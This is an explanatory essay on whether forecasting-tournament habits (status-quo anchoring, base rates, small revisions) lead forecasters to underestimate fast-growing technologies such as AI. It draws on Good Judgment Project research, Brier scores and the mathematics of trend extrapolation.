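# Do Forecasting Tournament Habits Underestimate Fast-Growing Technologies?

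## Forecasting terms and the claim in dispute

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Researchers began running large tournaments on world politics in 2011, and the people who did best shared some habits. They started from the present situation, asked how often similar things had happened before, and changed their estimates often but by small amounts. Several writers on artificial intelligence now argue that these habits, which work well for elections and border disputes, make forecasts of fast-growing technologies too low. Others answer that most predicted booms fall short and that cautious forecasts are usually more accurate.

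A forecast about mathematics illustrates the dispute. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to an AI system reaching gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. The subject experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 of 42 points. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that the Olympiad's coordinators certified this as a gold-medal score.

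One such miss is weak evidence, because events that deserve a probability of 2.3% happen about once in every 43 cases, and anyone who answers enough questions will see a few. The dispute is about whether the misses on fast-growing technologies are mostly underestimates, and whether the habits of good tournament forecasters are the reason.

### Tournaments and scores

A tournament question names an event, a deadline and a source that will decide the answer. For example, a question might ask whether two countries will sign a border agreement before 1 March, according to a given news agency. Participants enter a probability and may revise it until the question closes. The organisers have to remove every ambiguity beforehand so that they can score the forecasts. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), a paper on AI and human judgment, cautions that questions this clean do not represent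 the messiness of real situations. This matters here because a tournament can select only for skill at the kind of question it contains.

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. The team gave the name to the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, and writers now also use it for people with comparable records elsewhere. Forecasters earn the label through their results, not their knowledge of a subject, and those results come mostly from questions that close within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament as people with "a track record of predictive accuracy over short time horizons".

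The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single yes-or-no question it is

B = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Organisers average B over all of a person's questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who gave the Olympiad gold medal 2.3% gets (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955, close to the worst possible mark of 1. At 8.6% the mark is 0.835, and someone who shrugged and entered 50% gets 0.25. Had no system managed it, the three marks would have been 0.0005, 0.007 and 0.25.

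So a forecaster who chooses 2.3% over 8.6% gains about 0.007 if the event doesn't happen and loses about 0.12 if it does. On average, the lower forecast still scores better whenever the true chance is below 5.45%, the midpoint of the two.

The formula itself does not favour caution. If the true chance of an event is q, the average score of a forecast p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q, so people do best by entering what they believe. The mix of questions, however, can favour caution. If most of the dramatic events on the list fail to happen, people who lean towards "no" will tend to finish near the top, and organisers who select the top finishers may be selecting for that leaning as well as for skill.

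Some publications use an older version of the score that adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, for example, gives random guessing a score of 0.53 on this scale for one year of the project. On yes-or-no questions, halving such a score makes it comparable with scores from the formula above.

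### Base rates, views and simple rules

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If 20 of 200 heads of government in similar countries left office within a year, the base rate is 10%. A forecaster asked about another head of government would start at 10%, then adjust a little for the details of that case. Starting from comparable cases is called the outside view, while the inside view starts from the details of the case itself, such as a prime minister's majority, her health, or a current scandal.

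A base rate is easy to calculate, and nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the reference class. For the Olympiad question, a forecaster in 2022 might have chosen grand challenges in AI that enthusiasts expected to be solved within three years, or school mathematics tests on which machine scores were already rising. Both classes are defensible, and they could give quite different base rates. A forecaster taking the inside view would instead have looked at what the systems of 2022 got wrong, how much computing power their makers planned to buy, and which research ideas were being developed.

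Two mechanical rules serve as benchmarks for human forecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute used both. Under a no-change forecast, a quantity or situation stays as it is now. For example, next year's price equals today's, and an event that has not yet happened does not happen before the deadline. Trend extrapolation projects a quantity forward at its past growth rate. Neither rule requires judgment beyond the choice of data, so human forecasters should be able to beat both.

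The two rules give nearly the same forecasts for quantities that barely change, so the advice to "start from the status quo" is clear in those cases. For a quantity that has grown by a third every year for a decade, "the status quo" could mean either its present size or growth of a third a year. Much of the argument depends on which meaning forecasters use in practice.

### Growth, ceilings and benchmarks

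A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in each period. Its doubling time, T, is then constant, and its size after t years is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

where x₀ is the size at the start. An annual growth rate g gives T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), so that 10% a year doubles a quantity in a little over seven years and 41% a year doubles it in two.

Nothing in the physical world does this for ever. The standard picture of growth that runs into a limit is the logistic curve,

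x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

in which K is the ceiling, m is the moment at which the quantity reaches half of it, and r sets the speed. The proportional growth rate at any moment is r(1 − x/K). At 1% of the ceiling a quantity is therefore growing at 99% of its full initial rate, and at 10% of the ceiling still at 90%. Someone with a few years of noisy data from the early stretch cannot tell a logistic curve from an exponential one, and the data from that stretch carry almost no information about K. Both camps in the dispute accept that growth ends. They differ over how well anyone can tell when.

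Many forecasts about AI concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The score is often the percentage of tasks solved, so it cannot exceed 100. It can therefore rise quickly through the middle of its range and then flatten while the systems keep improving. The Olympiad has new problems every year and human markers, but forecasters treat a medal there in much the same way, as a threshold that a machine either has or has not crossed.

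### The claim that the habits forecast too low

The dispute concerns quantities that people have measured for some years and that have grown at a fairly steady percentage rate. The claim is that people selected for success in tournaments on world politics will tend to forecast these quantities too low, and that each of their three main habits contributes.

A forecaster who anchors on the status quo, meaning the present level of a growing quantity, starts with too low an estimate, and the gap widens the further off the deadline is. In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker borrows a caricature of this reasoning from the writer Scott Alexander, in which people in early 2020 said there was no reason to panic about Covid because the United States had only ten cases. The worry was how fast that number might grow, not how high it already was.

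Base rates also fail for things no machine has ever done. There are no past occurrences to count, and a forecaster can mistake this for a low base rate, even though there are also none just before any first occurrence. She can avoid the problem by choosing a different class, such as the times a rising score has reached the next round number, but she will not find that class if she habitually picks the nearest one.

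Small revisions work well when each piece of news carries little information. But when a quantity doubles at regular intervals, each increase is larger than the last, so a forecaster who revises by the same modest amount each time falls further behind with every revision. The three habits also reinforce one another. After a surprise, the forecaster moves up to the new level, treats it as the status quo, and is then liable to be surprised again. If the claim is right, forecasters should keep missing in the same direction even after they know about their earlier misses.

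Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, argues that a record on geopolitical questions gives little reason to defer to superforecasters about AI, and that they use the wrong reference class when they treat AI as an ordinary new technology. Benjamin Todd makes a milder argument in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He writes that selecting forecasters on near-term current events "could fail to generalise" to long-range and radically novel ones. He still gives some weight to every group he reviews, and he expects the forecasts of AI company leaders, who predict the fastest progress, to prove somewhat too early.

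The discussion section of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, contains an older argument for extending the trend. The argument is that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but longer-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been "impressively regular". If that is right, growth rates have base rates of their own, and extrapolating a trend would be a use of the outside view that compares rates of growth instead of events.

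The claim also has a weakness, because a forecaster can apply the advice about the status quo, base rates and gradual revision to the growth rate itself. A superforecaster who did so would extend the curve and revise her estimate of its slope in small steps. The claim therefore has to be that superforecasters do not usually work this way on technology questions, and we can establish that only from their actual forecasts.

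### The claim that caution is usually right

The rival claim is that most forecast booms disappoint, so a forecaster who discounts them will be right more often than wrong. Part of the argument for this claim is selection bias. People ask forecasting questions about a technology because it is growing fast or because someone has promised that it will. Technologies whose growth flattened early are discussed less, so following trends looks safer than it was. The proper reference class for a promising growth curve would include every curve that looked as promising at the same age, but few people keep such a list.

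The dispute also concerns ceilings on growth. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so a forecaster who extrapolates the trend will eventually overshoot unless she can predict when growth will slow. Forecasters who expect the slowdown too early lose a little accuracy each year, while those who miss it can be wrong by a large multiple, because their error compounds at the same rate as their forecast.

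A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work), calls AI company chiefs' statements weak evidence because of the incentives of their position. The commenter prefers surveys of outside experts and superforecasters, whose predicted dates for AGI tend to be much later. Good Judgment, the company that continues the work of the Good Judgment Project, similarly complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that every few months a new AI benchmark result excites journalists and the nuance gets lost. The company has a commercial interest in the reputation of superforecasters, as AI companies have in the reputation of AI.

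Zucker criticizes the cautious default but calls "things continue roughly as they were" reasonable for most questions on most days. He objects only to applying it to unprecedented situations, where he argues that experts tend to fall back on it until the proof is overwhelming. A defender of base rates can fairly answer that nearly every enthusiast believes her own case is unprecedented. A critic who dismisses superforecasters for reasoning poorly about AI is also using her own inside view to judge that reasoning, and whether to trust the inside view is the question in dispute.

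Both claims can be true. A cautious forecaster could be right about most of a hundred touted technologies but badly wrong about the few that had already been doubling steadily for years, and those few might matter more than all the others combined. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether anyone can identify those few in advance, and from what evidence.

The answer may also depend on what the forecasting question measures. Capability questions are about what a technology can do, such as how high the best AI system scores on a benchmark. Adoption and impact questions are about how widely people use it, or how it affects revenue, jobs or output. Habits, budgets and laws can hold back growth in these measures even after the technology is ready.

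The dispute affects how much weight each kind of forecaster should get. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of methods for forecasting AGI, recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Governments and companies forecasting the 2030s could then weight the three groups by their records on these nearer questions. The plan assumes that skill on nearer questions carries over to distant ones. Critics question the same kind of assumption when people treat a record of forecasting world politics as a guide to forecasting AI.

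## The Good Judgment Project: where base rates and small updates proved accurate

The evidence for the cautious habits comes largely from one competition. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set five university-based teams to forecast world events. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports that each team ran its own tournament on the same questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won the first two years. According to Hickman's *How Not To Predict The Future* (2024), its lead was so large that IARPA cancelled the remaining competitions. The project continued collecting forecasts until 2015, for four seasons in all.

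### How the tournament worked

Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests, so the volunteers were not a cross-section of the public. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that 83% were men and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Forecasters predicted, for example, whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. In the first two years, the team scored 199 questions, which stayed open for an average of 102 days.

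The team used the older, 0-to-2 form of the Brier score, on which a constant 50% forecast gets 0.5. Each forecast stood until the forecaster changed it. The team scored it for every day the question was open and averaged the daily scores, so reaching the right answer earlier produced a better score. Everyone who answered enough questions received the same gift certificate, regardless of accuracy. A good score earned only a place on a leader board and, for the very best, the title of superforecaster.

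After the first season the team took the five best people from each of its 12 experimental groups, roughly the top 2%, and placed these 60 superforecasters in five teams of their own. In the second season they beat every other group by a wide margin, whereas their scores should have drifted back towards the average if luck had put them there. The result doesn't isolate individual talent, because the superforecasters also had able, hard-working new teammates. Mellers and co-authors (2015) call them "partly discovered and partly created" in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*.

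### Training, teams and traits

The rest of the volunteers took part in a randomised experiment. Some received about 45 minutes of training and others none, and some worked alone while others shared news and arguments in teams. These are the average Brier scores from the second season, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
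| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last week. Much of their advantage therefore came from their initial forecasts.

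The training taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates, and extrapolate over time when a variable was continuous. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone, et al., 2015) describes this last lesson as "identifying and extrapolating persistent trends". So the project did not teach its forecasters to ignore growth trends, although the emphasis may have shifted later. "Historical trends" was one of five principles in the first version of the training, but by the third season "hunt for the right information" had replaced it in the training's acronym.

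*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen et al., 2016) followed the training through all four seasons. Trained forecasters scored 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than untrained ones. In the last season, the team asked trained forecasters to mark which principles they had used in each written explanation of a forecast. Forecasts that relied on a comparison class, the project's term for a reference class, were more accurate, with an average score of 0.17 compared with 0.42 for all explanations with a marked principle. The principles about political actors and institutions had no such link with accuracy. Forecasters chose whether to use a comparison class, so careful people may simply have been both more likely to look for one and better at forecasting.

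The same paper gives an example of how a base rate can make an analyst less confident. In 2002 US intelligence agencies judged it highly probable that Iraq had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of the world's countries had such weapons, as did about 17% of those in the Middle East. Chang and colleagues found no sign that the analysts had considered any such base rate. Doing so would not have settled the question, but it might have made them less certain.

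Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 participants and found that the best forecasters were better at inductive reasoning and detecting patterns, knew more about politics, spent longer on each question and were more open-minded. Chang and colleagues confirmed the role of cognitive ability over four seasons, but not that of open-mindedness. These findings don't suggest that the best forecasters would fail to notice a trend.

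### What small updates measure

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people working independently on 481 questions. On a random half of the questions, they measured how often each person entered a new forecast and how large each revision was. They used these measurements to predict accuracy on the other half, so that a lucky guess on one question could not affect both the measurements and the accuracy results. They then split the forecasters at the median on both measures. People who made small, frequent revisions had an average error score of 0.292, compared with 0.432 for those who made large, infrequent ones.

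A simulation in the same paper showed that even in this tournament, people should have revised their forecasts slightly more in response to news, not less. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the scores up to 4% worse, while revisions 20% to 30% larger made them about 0.3% better. Larger revisions would have improved the scores of 65% of the forecasters.

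Forecasters who made small revisions tended to be more accurate because their first estimates were good and needed little correction. How often people revised did not predict how accurate their first forecast was, but it was the best predictor of how accurate their last one was. The training did not recommend small revisions, though trained people's revisions were 12% smaller on average. These results give no reason to keep revisions small on an unfamiliar subject, where the first estimate may be far off.

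### What the questions had in common

According to AI Impacts, most of the tournament's questions were about events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The median question stayed open for 81 days.

Atanasov and colleagues found that 77% of the questions they could classify by outcome ended with the status quo intact. Timing mattered on 92% of questions, usually because they asked whether something would happen by a given date, and 73% both had this kind of deadline and ended with the status quo intact.

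A question about the South and East China Seas shows how small updates can improve a forecaster's score as a deadline approaches. On 1 September 2011 the team asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces there by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. If such events arrive at a steady rate, the estimate should be about 11% with two months left and about 4% with three weeks left. A forecaster can make these small revisions without reading any news, and each one improves her score if nothing happens. But on 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. As with the Olympiad forecast, a single miss is weak evidence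 against the method.

Hickman, who is a forecaster herself, describes two errors that the same habits would have prevented. In September 2022 she gave a 72% chance that Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year, when the crowd on the forecasting platform gave 94%. She had listed many ways he might lose the post and added up their small probabilities, but he kept it. In early 2023 forecasters on the same platform learned that Myanmar's junta had published new election rules and planned to test voting machines. The crowd's probability of an election that year rose from 35% to 58% in under a month, then fell to about zero by December, and no election was held.

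To test whether the results depended on questions like these, Atanasov and colleagues repeated their analysis separately on the questions that combined a deadline with a status-quo outcome and on all the rest. In the first set, larger revisions were associated with clearly worse scores. In the second, the relationship was about a third as strong and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The advantage of revising often was nearly the same in both sets. The researchers nevertheless conclude that their results would hold even if more questions had ended in change. For small revisions, the appendix supports that conclusion only weakly, because just 165 people had answered enough questions in the second set for the comparison.

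Few of the questions that these papers describe concern steadily growing quantities. Their examples include a no-fly zone over Syria, a Russian missile test and the recognition of a Palestinian state at the United Nations. One question was whether the price of Brent crude oil, which moves daily, would exceed $115 a barrel. Mellers, Stone and colleagues expected a numerate forecaster to ask how far the price was from the target and how often it moved that far in the time available. This method works well for a price that moves up and down. Atanasov and colleagues did not separate questions about growing quantities from the rest, so their results do not show how accurate forecasters were on those questions.

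The short horizons would have hidden a weakness there anyway. A quantity that grows by 30% a year rises only about 6% in 81 days, so a forecaster who ignored the growth would have been slightly too low. Over five years, her forecast would be too low by a factor of 3.7. The rule that a reasonable answer should lie between 10% and 90% also removed the questions a trend-follower would be surest about, such as whether a quantity that has risen every year for a decade will be higher in six months. It removed the most obvious non-events too, so the 77% is not simply a result of asking about absurd possibilities.

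Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to fields where large shifts are common, such as professional sport and clinical drug trials. Steady growth is a different kind of exception, because it consists of many small shifts in the same direction.

### Did superforecasters merely bet on no change?

The superforecasters' accuracy seems too high to have come from betting against change every time, even though 77% of questions ended in no change. On yes-or-no questions with that mix of outcomes, someone who always gave change a probability of zero would average a Brier score of 0.46, where lower is better. Someone who knew the overall frequency in advance and always entered 23% would average 0.35. The superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last. The comparison is rough, because the 77% covers all four seasons and some questions had more than two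 possible answers, but the gap is large.

We can also break the Brier score into parts. For yes-or-no events, on the scale from 0 to 1, the average score equals

B = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here N is the number of forecasts, and nₖ is how many of them gave the probability fₖ. The events given that probability happened with frequency oₖ, and ō is the frequency of events overall. The first term, calibration, measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The second, resolution, measures how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't. The last term depends only on the questions. A person who gives the same probability for every question has a resolution of zero, even if that probability is well chosen.

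The superforecasters stood out for their resolution, and Mellers and colleagues, in the 2014 paper, attribute their accuracy in large part to it. The four groups of independent forecasters in *Small steps to accuracy* also differed mainly in resolution, which accounted for 0.119 of the 0.140 gap between the best and worst groups. Someone who merely defended the status quo could not have gained that advantage.

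Superforecasters also revised their forecasts more than others did, in smaller steps. Atanasov and colleagues report that superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question, with an average revision of 11 percentage points, while independent forecasters made 2.0, with an average revision of 20 points. Since the first forecast isn't a revision, multiplying the average number of revisions by their average size gives about 45 points of total movement on a typical question for a superforecaster and 20 for an independent forecaster.

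It is harder to show that the extra revisions improved accuracy. Every group in the second season improved as deadlines approached, partly because a question gets easier with less time left. Among the 175 superforecasters whom Atanasov and colleagues examined separately, those who revised most often scored only slightly better, and the difference could have been due to chance. The revision counts also don't measure how quickly forecasters reacted to news.

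### Tetlock's experts and the rules that beat them

Trend-following also has a good record in political forecasting, according to evidence from Tetlock. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* he collected, by Zucker's account, 82,000 predictions from 284 experts. Some predictions were for up to five years ahead, much further than most of IARPA's questions. Collins, in a chapter about the book also titled *Expert Political judgment*, explains that each expert spread ten points over three possible outcomes. One question might ask whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and another whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher.

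In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that simple algorithms which predicted a continuation of the recent past outperformed the experts. Generalised autoregressive distributed lag models outperformed the experts by a much wider margin. These models use past data to estimate how a variable depends on its own recent values and those of related variables, and then project that relationship forward.

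Predicting that the recent past will continue means predicting no change on the question about the government, but another year of 2.5% growth for an economy that has been growing at that rate. A forecaster who assumed constant output would have put all ten points on growth below 1.75%. On the growth question, the rule that beat the experts extrapolated the trend.

This is good evidence against experts who trust their own stories over the data. It is weaker evidence for extending the curve of a new technology, because national economies usually grow by a few per cent a year and have long records, whereas a technology that doubles every year or two may have only a few data points. Hickman also points out that the study did not directly compare the experts with the kind of non-experts who later earned the title of superforecaster, so we cannot tell from it whether a trend model would have beaten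 those non-experts too.

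## How the same habits fall behind a quantity that doubles

Suppose a quantity stands at 10 today and has doubled every six months for as long as anyone has measured it. Assume for now that it doubles four more times over the next 24 months and reaches 160.

A no-change forecast for that date is 10, which is 16 times too low. A forecaster who wants to allow for growth might notice that the quantity rose by 5 over the last half-year and add 5 for each of the next four half-years. Her forecast of 30 is still more than five times too low, because she assumed the quantity would keep growing by the same amount instead of the same percentage.

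Other forecasters might split the difference between no change and the full trend, which they can do in two ways. The ordinary average of 10 and 160 is 85. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the midpoint is √(10 × 160) = 40, which is the same as assuming one doubling a year from now on. Both methods give the trend "half the weight", but if the trend continues, the ordinary average is too low by a factor of 1.9 and the logarithmic midpoint by a factor of 4. If growth stops today, the ordinary average is too high by a factor of 8.5 and the logarithmic midpoint by a factor of 4. Only a record of past forecasts can show how much weight a trend deserves.

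This table gives each method's forecast for month 24 as the date approaches and the quantity climbs through 20, 40 and 80:

| Method | At month 0 | At month 6 | At month 12 | At month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Add the last half-year's gain each time | 30 | 50 | 80 | 120 |
| Equal mix, logarithmic scale | 40 | 57 | 80 | 113 |
| Equal mix, ordinary scale | 85 | 90 | 100 | 120 |
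| Trend extrapolation | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

By month 18 no method is off by more than a factor of two, so short horizons hide most of the difference here too.

### Small revisions and the gap they leave

The no-change forecaster in the table at least adopts each new reading in full. Now consider one who moves only part of the way. Let yₜ be the logarithm of the quantity at time t and fₜ her forecast of it. After each reading she corrects a fraction a of her last error:

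fₜ₊₁ = fₜ + a(yₜ − fₜ)

Statisticians call this rule simple exponential smoothing. If the logarithm rises by g every period, her error eₜ = yₜ − fₜ changes like this:

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)eₜ + g

In each period she removes a fraction a of the gap, and growth then adds g to it. The gap stops changing when these two amounts are equal, that is, when a·e = g. So it settles at

e = g/a

and stays there however many readings she sees. If a = 0.25 and the quantity doubles once per period, she ends up permanently four doublings, or 16 times, too low. In the running example, suppose she begins with a correct estimate of 10 and revises every half-year. Her forecasts for the next four readings are 10, 12, 16 and 24, while the readings are 20, 40, 80 and 160. After two years she is 6.7 times too low and still losing ground.

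Nobody would forecast 24 for the next reading right after seeing a published figure of 80. People use a fraction like 0.25 when each reading is noisy, as with opinion polls, and they can't tell a real change from a measurement error. Someone who trusts the readings uses a = 1, and their forecast for the next reading is one doubling too low. For a forecast h periods ahead, the gap is g/a + (h − 1)g. With a = 1 and h = 4, the gap is four doublings, the same as when a no-change forecast gives 10 and the actual value is 160.

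Revising more often shortens the lag, which in time equals the interval between revisions divided by a. A forecaster who corrects a quarter of her error every six months stays 24 months behind, while one who corrects a quarter of it every month stays four months behind, and her forecast is too low by a factor of about 1.6. Atanasov and colleagues found that the best tournament forecasters made frequent, small revisions. When the quantity is growing, the small steps increase the lag, though the frequency reduces it.

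Forecasts that average past readings have the same defect. In *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, Nau plots forecasts that average the last 3, 5, 9 and 19 readings. The readings they use are on average 2, 3, 5 and 10 periods old, and the forecasts tend to trail turning points by the same number of periods. In exponential smoothing with smoothing constant a, the average age of the data is 1/a periods, or four when a is 0.25.

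The lag disappears if the forecaster also updates her estimate of the growth rate. Charles Holt published a way of doing this in 1957, and the textbook section *Trend methods* gives his equations. The forecaster keeps a level ℓ and a growth estimate b, and forecasts ℓ + b for the next period. If e is the error of her last forecast, we can rearrange Holt's two updating rules as

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

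bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + αβeₜ

where α and β are fractions that set how fast she learns. Suppose a constant gap e remained. Then b would increase by αβe every period, so her forecasts would climb faster and faster and could not stay a fixed distance below a straight line. The only gap that can persist is zero, and at that point b equals g.

How long this takes depends on her first estimate of growth. If she starts at zero and sets both fractions to 0.25, her forecast is still 4.8 times too low after two years, and the gap takes five years to fall below one doubling. She then overshoots slightly. If she starts with the growth rate already on record, there is never a gap. In the tournament, small revisions went with accuracy because the first estimates were good. Here, they likewise depend on a good first estimate of growth.

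For this to work on a doubling quantity, Holt's method has to run on logarithms. If the forecaster applies it to the raw numbers, b is an amount rather than a percentage. Even with both fractions at 1, she forecasts 15 when the quantity is about to go from 10 to 20, then 30 when it is about to reach 40, and her forecasts stay 25% too low. In *Further Notes on Lagging Forecasts*, Gardner recalls finding related errors, about 23 of them, in exponential smoothing formulas that journal articles and textbooks had repeated over 20 years. All of them were in linear-trend models, and all made the forecasts lag behind the data.

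### When a run of revisions is a warning

The forecasters above were estimating a level, and an estimate of a rising level should rise. A forecast for a fixed date is different. If a forecaster expects to put the chance of an event at 60% next month, she already has reason to put it at 60% today. A sound forecaster's probability therefore equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

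E[pₜ₊₁ | what she knows at t] = pₜ

The same holds for the expected value of a quantity on a fixed date. She will revise it when news arrives, but she can't know beforehand whether it will go up or down. In the table, the trend forecast for month 24 never changes. All the others rise at every revision, and anyone who knew the growth rate could have predicted this.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether forecasters use all the information they have. If they do, their revisions should not be correlated with their earlier revisions. He ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and in 50 the correlation was positive, so upward revisions tended to follow upward revisions. Forecasters who absorb part of the news at once and the rest later would produce this pattern.

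A related test applies to probabilities. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021) compares how much a person's probability moves with how much her uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a sound forecaster, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average, so it should average 0.25 on a question that starts at 50% and ends in a clear yes or no. Forecasters who under-react to news change their probabilities too little, and those who over-react change them too much.

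Their paper also shows why one long run of revisions in the same direction proves little. They imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe in one of the three remaining periods. If each period has a 50% chance of a gaffe, a rational observer who sees none will raise the probability of a win from 1/8 to 1/4 to 1/2 to 1.

The observer revises upward every time without making a mistake, because each rise balances the risk of a sudden fall to zero. The same reasoning explains the weekly reductions on the South China Sea question, where months passed before anything happened.

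Detecting under-reaction therefore takes many questions. For 200 independent questions that start at 50%, sound forecasts should produce a combined movement that averages 50, and Augenblick and Rabin's most cautious bounds put it between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. With 20 questions, those bounds have no lower limit, so even almost no movement would be consistent with sound forecasting. Their main test is more sensitive, but it also needs independent questions, and twenty questions about AI benchmarks are not independent if the same wave of investment is raising all the scores.

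Augenblick and Rabin applied the main test to data from the Good Judgment Project, with 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. This is evidence against the idea that tournament forecasters are generally slow to update, at least on world politics. It also fits poorly with the simulation by Atanasov and colleagues, in which slightly larger revisions would have improved the scores.

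*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers one possible explanation. In a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, people over-reacted to weak evidence and under-reacted to strong evidence. Forecasters who do the same could move too much in total and still revise too little after major news. A doubling that arrives on schedule is weak evidence for a forecaster who already expected it, but strong evidence for one who gave it a 5% chance. If the pattern holds for technology questions, the forecaster who gave it a 5% chance is more likely to revise too little.

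### Small differences in pace, large differences in probability

Many questions about technology ask whether a quantity will reach a threshold by a given date. For example, going from 10 to 80 within 12 months takes three doublings, so the quantity has to double every four months or faster.

A forecaster won't know the doubling time exactly. Suppose the logarithm of her estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. She then gives roughly a two-thirds chance that the true doubling time is within a factor of 1.65 of her median M. The probability that the quantity crosses the line is

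P = Φ(ln(4/M) / 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A median of 7 months gives about 13%, 6 months gives 21%, 5 months gives 33% and 4 months gives 50%.

The forecasters who gave 13% and 50% both accept that the quantity is growing exponentially. The first expects it to reach 80 in about 21 months and the second in 12, a difference that would look modest on a chart. If the deadline were 21 months away, they would give 50% and 87%. So we can't tell from a low probability on a threshold question whether the forecaster ignored the growth or merely expected a slower pace.

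Overconfidence about the pace can lower the probability further. With a median of 7 months, reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the probability from 13% to about 1%. A forecast as low as the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad gold medal could therefore come from anchoring on the status quo or from a trend forecast with too narrow a range. To tell these apart, a tournament has to ask forecasters for the quantity itself at several dates, or for their range.

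### Two base rates for one question

A forecaster who uses base rates to avoid arguments about pace still has to choose what to count, and that choice can change the forecast. Suppose she has eight years of records and the question is whether the quantity will go from 10 to 40 in the next year. It has never reached 40, but it quadrupled in each of the eight years. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success, after s successes in n trials, as (s + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 10% if she counts the years in which the quantity reached 40, and 90% if she counts the years in which it quadrupled.

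Forecasters also have to choose a reference class for real questions, though the choice is less stark. For example, they might be asked whether AI systems will pass a given score on a new benchmark by next December. One possible class is dramatic events with a deadline. In the Good Judgment Project, 23% of the questions that Atanasov and colleagues could classify ended in change. Another is earlier benchmarks in the year after their launch. If, say, the best system had passed a comparable score on 12 of 20 of them, the base rate would be 60%.

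Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such classes the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and we can't decide which class to use from the frequencies alone. In a 2007 paper, Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects most accounts of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency. He proposed treating every probability as conditional on some description of the case. That removes the puzzle about what the "true" probability is, but a forecaster still has to decide which description to use.

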